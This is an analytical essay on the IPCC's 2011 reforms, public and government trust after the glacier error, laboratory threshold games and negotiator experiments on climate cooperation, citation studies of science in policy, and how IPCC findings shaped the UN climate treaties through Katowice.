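The IPCC adopted its main reforms in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. Member governments set up an executive committee to act between their meetings, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011), and agreed on a conflict-of-interest policy. At the same session they adopted a procedure for handling alleged errors, which they amended in 2013 (IPCC, 2013). In June 2012 the IPCC announced that it had finished responding to the review.

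Under the IPCC's error procedure, anyone can report a possible mistake, and the panel must investigate it. The procedure covers errors of fact that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. The glacier date would have qualified, because Fowler had pointed the authors to contrary evidence before publication. The procedure does not allow changes to reflect later research (IPCC 2024), so critics and governments cannot use it to reopen a finished report whenever a new study appears.

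The conflict-of-interest policy requires authors, review editors and the IPCC's leaders to declare relevant interests on a form. Member governments added the form, and a committee to oversee the policy, in November 2011, according to an IPCC (2016) review. The IPCC (2016) policy defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, and working for a company with a stake in the findings does not automatically exclude anyone. An employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco is an author on the seventh assessment, and company employees also sit on the UN AI Panel.

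### How much trust did the IPCC lose?

Trust in climate scientists fell in the United States around this time, at least for a while. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in Americans' belief in climate change, their sense of the risk, and their trust in scientists. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The study examined the effect of the leaked emails, not the glacier error. The United States also went through a deep recession and a partisan fight over a climate bill between the two surveys, so it is difficult to isolate any one cause.

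Over a longer period the change disappears. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006 and 74% did in 2020. When the group asked about the IPCC's mistakes in June 2010, only one in four Americans remembered hearing or reading anything about them, and 81% of those could recall no details. 13% of Americans said the mistakes showed that IPCC reports should not be trusted. The two sets of surveys asked different questions, but their results are compatible if trust dipped among some groups and later recovered. Either way, few members of the public seem to have lost trust in the IPCC because of the glacier error itself.

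The evidence about governments is anecdotal, and the best of it comes from India, whose rivers and glaciers were the subject of the false claim. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, told reporters that India should not depend only on the IPCC, which did no original research. The Hindu reported him as saying that a network of Indian institutions would make its own assessment. India had launched this network in October 2009, before the IPCC admitted the error, and India's Ministry of Environment and Forests (2010) listed it among its achievements on 6 January. The launch is therefore not evidence that the admission made the government lose trust in the IPCC, and Ramesh himself denied that the network was a rival. In early February the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the network would contribute to the next IPCC report and said that India had "full confidence in the IPCC process",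 according to Padma (2010).

Politicians say such things for diplomatic reasons, and Pachauri was Indian and still had the Indian government's support. But India chose to put more of its own scientists into the IPCC when it could have stayed away. This is roughly what Biermann's argument would predict, since a government that doubts other people's experts has a reason to involve its own.

### Closeness to governments

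People who study the IPCC disagree about whether its ties to governments make it more legitimate or less.

One argument for involving governments closely is that they are the main audience and are more likely to accept a report they helped to shape. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed after its organisers kept it apart from the negotiators. Involving governments also gives countries with few scientists a say. Nearly half the world's countries had no author in the IPCC's first four assessments, but every member government has a seat in the plenary and can block a sentence. *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*, a study of who holds power in the organisation, finds that relations between governments are changing old patterns of dominance. Officials can also push for accuracy. On the glaciers, the Indian government asked for a reference that the authors should have asked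 for themselves.

The weakest part of the defenders' case is their claim that governments want different things, so their pressures may cancel out, and that authors can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters. The pressures would cancel out only if delegations were about equally strong, and they are not. The InterAcademy Council noted that approval meetings commonly end with an all-night session, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. Authors can refuse changes, but an author who works for a government may have to refuse his own employer, whose delegates are in the room.

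Critics also point out that governments influence reports long before the plenary. In *Effectively empowering*, Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021) argue that the power of member states is one reason global assessments have struggled to include a wider range of experts. They add that negotiations over summaries include governments but exclude campaign groups and industry, although cities, companies and communities make many of the decisions that affect the environment. Reports designed to satisfy diplomats may therefore be of little use to city leaders.

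A government can also withdraw its scientists. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept the United States out of an IPCC planning meeting and reportedly ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment. It has one in the seventh, whose listing gives a retirement date of April 2025. But the seventh assessment still has 55 authors at American institutions, more than in any country except Britain, so a hostile government could not remove all of a country's scientists.

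Political influence can also make a summary emphasize harm more. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found that the IPCC's 2007 summary on impacts focused more on the harm from climate change than the chapters did, and that governments had agreed to this approach. People who worry that oil exporters water down the science have reason to worry about changes in the other direction too.

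The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. Ministers may trust a report more because their officials approved it, while a scientist or campaigner may trust it less for the same reason. But governments can take part without having a veto over the wording. Their written comments on a draft can expose a missing reference, as India's did, and the authors remain free to reject them. A veto gives governments a stronger sense of ownership, but it produces the omissions and vague phrases for which approved summaries are known. The glacier paragraph is much stronger evidence for written review than for a veto.

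The InterAcademy Council moved partway towards this distinction. It recommended that governments send written comments before the plenary. It also suggested that they might adopt summaries section by section, which would be faster and leave less room for political interference, but governments kept their right to approve every line.

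## What a shared report changes in officials' beliefs and in cooperation between states

Governments argue all night over the wording of an IPCC summary, presumably because they expect it to affect what somebody does. The IPCC cannot punish anyone, so it can only have such an effect by changing beliefs. An official who learns that warming will do more damage than she thought may want her own country to cut emissions faster. A report that every government has accepted may also change what she expects *other* countries to do, and therefore which policy serves her own country best. Economists have tested this second effect in laboratory games played for money, and another team tested the first on officials at the 2015 climate summit in Paris.

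### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Economists usually describe cutting emissions as a prisoners' dilemma, in which all countries gain if all of them cut, but each gains more by leaving the cuts to the others. Information alone does little to change these incentives, because a government can accept all of the IPCC's findings and still conclude that it would lose more than it gains from its own cuts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether the incentives change when crossing a threshold brings catastrophic losses for everyone.

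The researchers recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The researchers did not tell the players that the game had anything to do with the climate.

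Without a threshold, the game would be a prisoners' dilemma. A player who buys a cheap chip would pay 10 cents and get 5 cents back, although the chip would pay the group 50 cents in all. Players who care only about their own winnings would therefore buy nothing.

A threshold of 150 changes the sums. The obvious plan is for each player to buy 15 chips, ten cheap and five dear, for €6. The table gives what one player ends up with:

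| | She buys 15 chips | She buys none |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine buy 15 each | €32.50 | €22.75 |
| The other nine buy none | €10.75 | €16.00 |

If the others stick to the plan, buying her share leaves her €9.75 better off than buying none. Buying one chip fewer than her share would save her €1 but cost her €15.05. She therefore contributes out of self-interest. But one player can buy at most 20 chips, so if the others buy none, she cannot prevent the loss and does best to buy none herself. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing her own choice alone. Economists call this a coordination game. The players don't need enforcement as long as each is confident that the others will do their part.

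In another version, the players bought their chips without knowing the threshold. A computerised wheel then picked it, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. The group still does best by ruling out the loss. If all ten players buy 20 chips, each pays €11, gets €10 back and ends with €30.

If nine players have bought 20 chips each, every €1 chip the tenth player buys lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her (1% of €15), and she also gets 5 cents back, so she spends €1 for a benefit of 20 cents. If she skips all ten €1 chips, she saves €10, gives up €2 and can expect to end with €38. The other players have the same incentive. Once they have all dropped their €1 chips, the group holds only 100 chips, catastrophe is practically certain, and the cheap chips lose money too, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to buy nothing.

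The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Ten groups played each version:

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed (chips) | Average total bought (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151.9 | 150.9 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 149.1 | 155.5 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 166.3 | 77.2 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 167.0 | 79.9 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets and then bought about half as many chips. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had made these proposals to get other people to contribute. When everyone knew the threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 18% did. Even so, the students were less selfish than the theory assumes. It predicts that they would buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips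 and no more.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. In those versions the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and even €10 is more than a player saves by not contributing. Research on how bad the damage will be can still matter, because contributing in this game stops being worthwhile once the expected loss falls below €5.25. If officials believe that climate change will cost their country very little, evidence of greater harm could raise their estimate enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Beyond that point, more evidence of harm gives them no further reason to cooperate, but a better estimate of where the threshold lies might.

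### How narrow the range has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates how much more precise that estimate would have to be. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide. Within the range, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, so it is worth 15/R euros to its buyer, plus the usual 5 cents. The buyer recovers the €1 price only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be at most about 15.8.

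They tried ranges on both sides of this line, all centred on 150. With a threshold between 145 and 155, an expensive chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer. Four of the ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six gave themselves at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a threshold between 140 and 160, the same chip is worth €0.80, and every group suffered the loss, as did every group with a range of 135 to 165. The study also gives results for a known threshold and for a range of 100 to 200, but these match the 2012 figures so closely that they probably come from the same groups.

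Trust declined more gradually than success did. The share of players who bought at least what they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range of possible thresholds widened.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better science will gradually improve cooperation. A panel could narrow a range from 100 chips to 30, a great scientific achievement, without changing the outcome. Real ranges are wide. For example, Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets would tip at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million.

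But the limit of 15.8 chips depends on prices. If an expensive chip had cost 60 cents instead of €1, the limit would have been about 27 chips, and the range of 140 to 160 should have been narrow enough. A panel that helps governments find cheaper ways to cut emissions may therefore help cooperation as much as one that locates the threshold more precisely.

In these games, players faced the same uncertainty throughout, but a real warning would arrive late, after years of not knowing. Hurlstone, White and Newell designed a game to reflect this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). They gave 240 people at the University of Western Australia $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the account fell short of the group's threshold, everyone in the group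 lost 90% of their remaining money.

Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, the researchers unexpectedly told some of these groups that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

| What the group knew | Average total paid in | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
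| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| $84–156 from round six | $109.40 | 38% |
| $108–132 from round six | $124.20 | 61% |

The precise warning led to a statistically significant increase in what people paid in the last five rounds. Their chances also improved from 42% to 61%, but with ten groups in each version, a gap of this size could easily be luck. The vaguer warning had no clear effect. Even the groups with the precise warning mostly aimed at the middle of the range. A group would have been completely safe if each player had paid $22 instead of $20, but only two of the ten groups collected the required $132.

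The 42% chance of success is higher than in Magdeburg, where failure was nearly certain, largely because of the range chosen. When the threshold can be as low as $0, any group that pays anything has some chance of success. The groups who knew only this range also paid close to the $107 that would have been best for them jointly, so their results are weak evidence of free-riding. The threshold was so uncertain that even a perfectly united group would have taken a gamble. Both kinds of game show that a warning has to be precise before it has much effect.

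### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg write that if scientists could identify the threshold for catastrophe with certainty, countries would "very likely" propose a safe target, pledge a fair share and keep their promises. This conclusion goes well beyond what a laboratory game can show. The ten students who played together were equally rich and stood to lose the same €15 within the hour. Countries differ greatly in wealth and in what they would lose, and a government that expects to come through the catastrophe fairly well has less reason to help prevent it. The students also spent their own money, whereas a minister imposes costs on today's voters to prevent losses that will fall mainly on later ones.

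Unlike the Magdeburg students, states can also negotiate for decades, see what other countries have done and adjust. They can write a treaty that restricts trade with countries that stay out, which Barrett and Dannenberg recommend when the threshold is uncertain. The collapse of cooperation among the students therefore does not show that cooperation among states will collapse.

The record of climate diplomacy doesn't settle the matter either. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, countries pledged far less than staying below 2°C would require. Their game predicts this shortfall, but so does an ordinary prisoners' dilemma with no threshold.

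The reasoning about incentives does carry over, as does the evidence that people follow it when money is at stake. The games show that information can change behaviour without enforcement, but under narrow conditions that the climate does not obviously meet. An agreed limit such as the Paris temperature goals gives governments a number to organise their pledges around, but it does not make a loss certain for any country that falls slightly short. For AI, nobody can yet say where such a threshold would be.

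Vague warnings may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced no threshold.

### What policymakers did with a forecast

The students had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about the threshold, but officials who read an IPCC report already have opinions and instructions from home. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the Paris conference in December 2015 for *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

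The interviewers first asked the officials how likely warming by 2100 was to fall in each of four ranges (less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C) if countries carried out the pledges they had made. The median official put the chance of staying below 2°C at 8%.

The interviewers then described a path on which global emissions stay roughly constant after 2030 and showed projections for it from 30 climate models used by the IPCC. Each official saw one of three charts, chosen at random and similar to figures in IPCC reports. The simplest was a box covering the central 90% of the projections, with a line for the average. The second added a dot for each model outside the box. The third showed a dot for every model. The interviewers then asked for the four probabilities again.

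Most officials moved their estimates towards the models' forecasts, but not far. About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved part of the way, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the officials' new estimates remained closer to their original ones than to the forecasts. Negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers did.

Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Officials who are confident in their first answer may see little need to change it. Negotiators may hesitate to give a figure that differs from their country's position, even in a private interview. Officials may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked. The interviewers asked them to take the emissions path as given, but people who work on climate policy may find it hard to set aside their doubts about whether emissions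 will follow it. If so, part of what looks like resistance to science is a judgement about politics, where officials have knowledge that the climate models don't include.

The chart with a dot for every model worked best. Officials who saw it were more likely to move their answers closer to the forecast in three of the four temperature ranges. This finding is fragile because the advantage was not statistically significant when the team measured the overall distance between the officials' answers and the forecasts. Still, adding the dots takes almost no effort. The IPCC used the simplest of the three formats in its 2013 report on physical science.

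The team repeated the main parts of the experiment in May 2016 with European MBA students playing delegates in a simulated climate negotiation. (The paper gives their number as both 140 and 113.) The students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the models, and about a quarter adopted the forecast almost exactly. The choice of chart made no difference to the students, so the IPCC would learn little about how to present its figures to ministers if it tested them only on students.

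All these figures are rough. Only 18% of the officials gave first estimates that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

Officials are less stubborn in other settings. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 local officials in Brazil, most of them mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores. After seeing the result of one randomised trial, the officials on average moved their estimates part of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to larger studies. The research may have influenced these officials more because they had no national position to defend and were judging a programme they could run themselves.

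### Taking part in an assessment

Some officials and scientists spend years on an assessment, which should give it more opportunity to change what they think than a few minutes with a chart would. Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, used participants' accounts to study how that happens. They looked at the fifth *Global Environment Outlook*, a broad review by UNEP, and at the mitigation report whose summary governments argued over in Berlin.

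According to the participants, the assessments worked mainly by connecting people who would not otherwise have talked to one another. In international negotiations, the assessments kept more officials involved in discussing global risks and gave them a common scientific basis. At home, participants passed on methods and translated global findings into terms their colleagues could use. The reports also revived public interest, which gave people inside and outside government arguments for defending or attacking existing policies. Individual researchers learned how to produce findings that officials wanted.

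This fits what Clark and colleagues found in earlier assessments, where much of the influence came from the years of meetings and drafts. It also suggests why a test with a single chart would miss much of that influence. But people who have given years of unpaid work to an assessment have a strong motive to believe that it mattered, and they cannot easily tell what their colleagues would have thought without it. The study helps identify routes by which ideas travel, but it cannot show how much travels along each one or whether it changes any decisions. All three researchers also published a paper that year with Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the mitigation report.

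### Following the citations

Citations leave a record that outsiders can count. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022), in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, searched Overton, an index of policy documents and the research they cite. They found 10,846 documents about climate change. The number peaked around the Copenhagen summit in 2009 and again in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement and a year after the IPCC completed its fifth assessment. The IPCC may not have caused the second peak, because its reports usually come out two or three years before a major summit, and summits prompt many policy documents with or without those reports.

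Bornmann and colleagues propose that science reaches the law through a chain of documents. The chain starts with an assessment, such as an IPCC report. Policy briefs and plain-language summaries draw on it, government reports written for a particular decision draw on those, and legislation comes last. An assessment may have tens of thousands of references, a brief often omits them on purpose, and a legal text usually has none. Counting citations therefore works worst for the documents that matter most. The team did not trace any finding from an assessment to a law, and suggests that future studies compare the wording of documents instead of looking for references.

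*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents in the policy index Overton and found that 92.3% had no detectable reference to scholarly work. The share varied widely between countries, languages and subjects, so a ranking of governments by how often they cite science may instead reflect how well Overton covers them. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of more than 18 million scientific publications from the 2010s.

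Citation counts also depend on what Overton treats as a policy document, which is anything written mainly for or by policymakers, including IPCC reports. In the climate study, the IPCC cited 54,251 climate papers, more than any other organisation. A scientist whose paper appears in an IPCC chapter has therefore been "cited in policy" even if no official reads that chapter. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank listed in a public database of organisations accused of spreading climate misinformation, cited 12,914 papers, compared with 5,008 for the World Health Organization.

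Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that changed an official's mind from one the official cited to defend an existing position. They also partly measure how well known a scientist already is. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) analysed 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations and found that scientists whose work these organisations had cited before were much more likely to be cited again.

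### Why a citation is not a cause

Publishers and academies often treat citations as proof of influence. When Springer Nature and Overton released a report at the COP30 climate summit, InterAcademy Partnership's *From publications to policy* described it as the strongest evidence so far that research is "shaping real policy decisions". The claim rested on a finding that policy documents related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals cite more research than other policy documents do. But those goals include health and climate, and officials would probably cite research on these subjects whether or not it changed their decisions.

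Clark and colleagues' test of influence is whether governments adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. This test is especially hard for the IPCC to meet because the panel does no research of its own. Without its reports, governments could still have read the underlying studies or asked their own scientists, some of whom write IPCC chapters. Even a minister who sincerely cites an IPCC report might have made the same decision after talking to her chief scientist.

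Insiders' claims also leave it unclear how much the IPCC itself contributed. Edenhofer, in a press release carried by the German science news service idw, said that carbon pricing had entered the political mainstream "in great part" because of "the assessments of the IPCC". He was in a good position to observe the change, but he had also helped to lead those assessments. Economists were recommending taxes on pollution long before the IPCC existed, and finance ministries have their own reason to favour such taxes, which raise revenue. *A road map for global environmental assessments* (Kowarsch, Jabbour and colleagues, 2017), the paper Edenhofer was promoting, states that IPCC assessments "informed and catalysed support for" the Paris Agreement. It is easy to believe that they informed support, but "catalysed" implies that there would have been less support without them, which needs separate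 evidence.

Hjort and colleagues ran the kind of test that could supply such evidence, though on a much simpler policy. At a convention for Brazilian mayors, they invited a randomly chosen half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials showing that the letters work. The researchers asked officials in the municipalities 15 to 24 months later whether they were sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability of sending the letters by 10 percentage points.

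Because invitations were random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the session, but they could not be sure which part of it worked. Some mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, or a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The letters were also cheap, easy to send and useful to a town whatever its neighbours did, whereas cutting emissions is expensive and difficult, and its benefit to a state depends on what other states do.

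IPCC reports are public, so the panel cannot randomise who receives them, but it could randomise the help governments get in using them. It could offer briefings or workshops to some governments a year before others, ask officials for their estimates beforehand, and decide in advance which policies to check later. With 195 governments, a difference of ten points would be too small to distinguish from chance. There are far more city governments, so the IPCC's forthcoming special report on cities would be better suited to a trial. Such a trial would measure the effect of a briefing, which is probably smaller than that of the whole assessment.

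Researchers cannot run this experiment on a treaty like the Paris Agreement, because there is only one case to observe. They have to reconstruct what governments wanted before a report came out, who introduced its findings into the talks, and whether the treaty contains anything that other pressures on governments would not explain. Alcamo (2017), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Global Environmental Assessments*, found no widely accepted procedure for comparing how well assessments perform. He proposed that each assessment map how its activities are supposed to affect policy and adopt measures shared by all assessments. Doing this before publication would help, because a panel's expectations could then turn out to be wrong, which is hardly possible when its members look for signs of success afterwards.

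## How climate reports entered the UN climate treaties

IPCC reports mattered in all three UN climate agreements, reached in 1992, 1997 and 2015. But a scientific finding seldom led directly to a treaty, as short histories suggest it did.

### The first report and the 1992 convention

The 1992 climate convention (UNFCCC) is the clearest case of an IPCC report leading to a UN climate treaty. The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990. That December, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a convention, and Resources' *Evolution and Key Provisions of the FCCC* credits the report with prompting this step. The negotiators adopted the UNFCCC in May 1992, and it gained 155 signatories at the Rio summit in June.

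Governments were considering a treaty before the IPCC had written anything. The United Nations, in its legal history of the climate convention, cites the discovery of the ozone hole and the heat wave of 1988 as sources of urgency. A scientific conference in Toronto that summer called for a 20% cut in emissions. According to a bibliography of climate governance published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, governments created the IPCC partly to regain control of a scientific process that was running ahead of them. In December 1988 the General Assembly asked the new panel to suggest elements for a possible convention.

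The reports' main contribution was to describe the problem. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so its concentration keeps rising even when emissions hold steady. The IPCC calculated in 1990 that stabilising the concentrations of the long-lived gases would require immediately cutting emissions by more than 60%. The convention follows this reasoning in its objective, which is to stabilise concentrations "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system".

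The commitment that went with this objective was far weaker. Developed countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which by the IPCC's calculations would have left concentrations rising. The George H. W. Bush administration opposed binding targets. *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change* explains that the negotiators wanted a text that a broad majority could support, and avoided specific policies that might limit participation. They also left "dangerous" undefined. The IPCC has never defined it either, because the definition depends on how much harm people will accept and who suffers it.

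Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, said the IPCC had educated many government officials about climate change, largely because governments were members, and that this made the officials more willing to negotiate. His account is plausible, and it is more about the panel's membership than the contents of its report.

### The second report and Kyoto

The convention's members then agreed, in the Berlin Mandate, to negotiate a protocol with numerical targets for developed countries. Climate Policy Info Hub calls the IPCC's second assessment an important reason for this decision and quotes the assessment's best-known finding, that the balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate".

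The IPCC approved that sentence in November 1995, too late to influence the Berlin conference, which ran from 28 March to 7 April that year (*Summary of the First Conference of the Parties for the Framework Convention*, 1995). Delegates in Berlin could draw on earlier IPCC work. They also had a legal reason to act, because the convention required them to review at their first meeting whether its commitments were adequate.

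The second assessment more plausibly influenced what happened in 1996. At a conference in Geneva that July, the United States announced its support for binding targets, and ministers issued a declaration endorsing the assessment as the most authoritative available. Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other governments objected, so the conference only took note of the declaration. Saudi Arabia and Russia also argued for "noting" an IPCC report in 2018.

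Governments set the targets in the Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, according to what each thought it could manage and what the others would tolerate. The European Union would cut its emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8% and Iceland by 10%. None of these targets came from the IPCC, and a figure like Iceland's could not be derived from climate science. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

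The IPCC supplied the unit in which countries would measure their targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol covers six gases, and a country can meet its target by cutting any of them, so negotiators needed a way to convert between them. They used the figures in the IPCC's second assessment, which counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A higher figure for methane would have made repairing gas pipes a cheaper way to comply and made raising cattle more expensive. The protocol also required countries to estimate their emissions by methods the IPCC had accepted.

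### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

Before 1.5°C, governments discussed a limit of 2°C, which they tended to present as coming from scientists. European Union ministers had endorsed it in 1996. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The IPCC had described the effects of different levels of warming but had not recommended a limit.

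Small island states rejected a 2°C limit on warming because rising seas and dying reefs would threaten their existence well before the world reached that temperature. They campaigned for 1.5°C at Copenhagen and lost, but the accord provided for a review by 2015 that would consider the lower limit. The islands could make their case again in that review, and the next IPCC assessment would be ready in time for it.

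The review included a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015, known as the structured expert dialogue, at which delegates questioned more than 70 experts, including IPCC authors. Delegates could ask what a finding meant without negotiating its wording. The two facilitators, the Swiss scientist Andreas Fischlin and the Chinese economist Zou Ji, reported in May 2015. They rejected the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C and proposed treating that figure as a "defence line" that governments should push as low as possible. They acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

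The fifth assessment, completed in 2014, supplied much of the evidence on risk. It also explained that, because carbon dioxide accumulates, warming stops only when net emissions fall to about zero. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement reflects this by aiming for a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century. The same assessment reported that in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C, emissions in 2050 were 40 to 70% lower than in 2010. G7 leaders supported the upper end of this range in June 2015 and called it an IPCC "recommendation", although the IPCC had not recommended it. Drafts at Paris included percentages of this kind, but negotiators kept them out of the treaty.

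The fifth assessment contained little about 1.5°C because few researchers had modelled how to limit warming to that level. The goal entered the treaty mainly through diplomacy. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a coalition that the European Union and the United States joined, and governments agreed in December 2015 to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

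Governments' political goals were ahead of the research when they adopted the treaty. In the adopting decision, they noted that emissions in 2030 would have to fall to 40 billion tonnes to stay below 2°C. They gave no figure for 1.5°C, referring instead to "a level to be identified" in a special report that they invited the IPCC to deliver in 2018.

### Where the 2018 figures went

Governments approved the summary of that report in South Korea in October 2018. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) notes that all three IPCC working groups had collaborated on the report, for the first time. In scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. In scenarios that kept warming to 2°C, they fell by about 25% over the same period and reached net zero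 around 2070.

The target of "net zero by 2050" came from both governments and scientists. Governments first chose the temperature limit, and scientists then used models to estimate the year by which emissions had to reach net zero to meet it. If the island states had again failed to secure a lower limit in Paris, the same models would have given a date of about 2070.

Governments first put the numbers in a major UN decision three years later, in the 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact. In Dubai in 2023, they replaced them with figures from the sixth assessment in their decision on the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement.

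| Text | Cut by 2030 | Net zero carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC special report, 2018 | about 45% from 2010 (carbon dioxide) | around 2050 |
| Glasgow Climate Pact, 2021 | 45% from 2010 (carbon dioxide) | around mid-century |
| IPCC sixth assessment, 2022–23 | 43% from 2019 (all greenhouse gases) | early 2050s |
| First global stocktake, 2023 | 43% from 2019 (all greenhouse gases) | by 2050 |

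The UN decisions match the IPCC's findings too closely for coincidence, but their wording is firmer. The 2018 report gave a range of 40 to 60% for the 2030 cut and 2045 to 2055 for net zero. The UN decisions give single figures, and "early 2050s" became "by 2050". News reports changed the findings more. EcoWatch's *U.S. Joins Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in Blocking Crucial Climate Report* said that emissions had to fall *to* 45% of their 2010 level, a cut of 55% rather than 45%.

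National laws are better evidence of influence, because a legislature has to decide what its own country will do. A week after the special report came out, British ministers asked their statutory climate advisers whether to tighten the existing target of an 80% cut by 2050. The advisers recommended net zero, and Parliament changed the law in June 2019. New Zealand's climate law of the same year copied the IPCC more directly. Its target was to cut methane from farming and waste by 24 to 47% by 2050, the same range as for agricultural methane in the special report's 1.5°C scenarios, although New Zealand measured the cut from 2017 and the IPCC from 2010. In October 2025 a later government announced that it would lower the range to 14 to 24%, and the IPCC had no means of objecting.

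Other countries have chosen a range of dates for net zero. In 2017, before the special report was published, Sweden legislated for net zero by 2045. China chose 2060 and India 2070. A global date does not determine each country's date, which also depends on a decision about whether rich countries should reach net zero first. By late 2025, net-zero pledges covered about 70% of the world's emissions, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*.

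### "Welcome" or "note"

Before the 2018 figures reached any UN decision, governments fought over whether to welcome the report. The dispute came to a head on 8 December 2018 at the COP24 climate conference in Katowice, Poland, where the scientific advisory body was meeting to finish its work for the week. Its chair, Paul Watkinson, had drafted a paragraph in which members "noted" the report and "welcomed" the experts' efforts.

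The Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked the meeting to welcome the report itself. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) lists support from the least developed countries, the European Union, Canada, South Africa and others. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia preferred the chair's text.

REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) reproduces the exchange. The Russian delegate welcomed the authors' work but saw no need to welcome the report. The Saudi delegate insisted that nobody had formally objected to the draft. The delegate from St Kitts and Nevis then objected formally and said, to applause, that if anything was ludicrous, it was that governments could not welcome a report they had requested.

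After a huddle of more than an hour, Watkinson offered a compromise that dropped "noted" and welcomed only the experts' efforts. The four oil producers had objected to stronger wording, but it was the report's supporters who turned the compromise down. The islands, the European Union, Ethiopia and a group of Latin American countries preferred no text to a weak one. Without consensus, the item passed automatically to the next session.

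The United States opposed welcoming the report because doing so "would denote endorsement", according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. Saudi Arabia pointed to open questions and uncertainties in the science, according to the Wuppertal Institute, a German research centre. Yet both countries had let the summary through in October, when either could have blocked it. In December they resisted moving its findings from a scientific document into a diplomatic one, where other governments could cite them as something all parties had agreed to act on.

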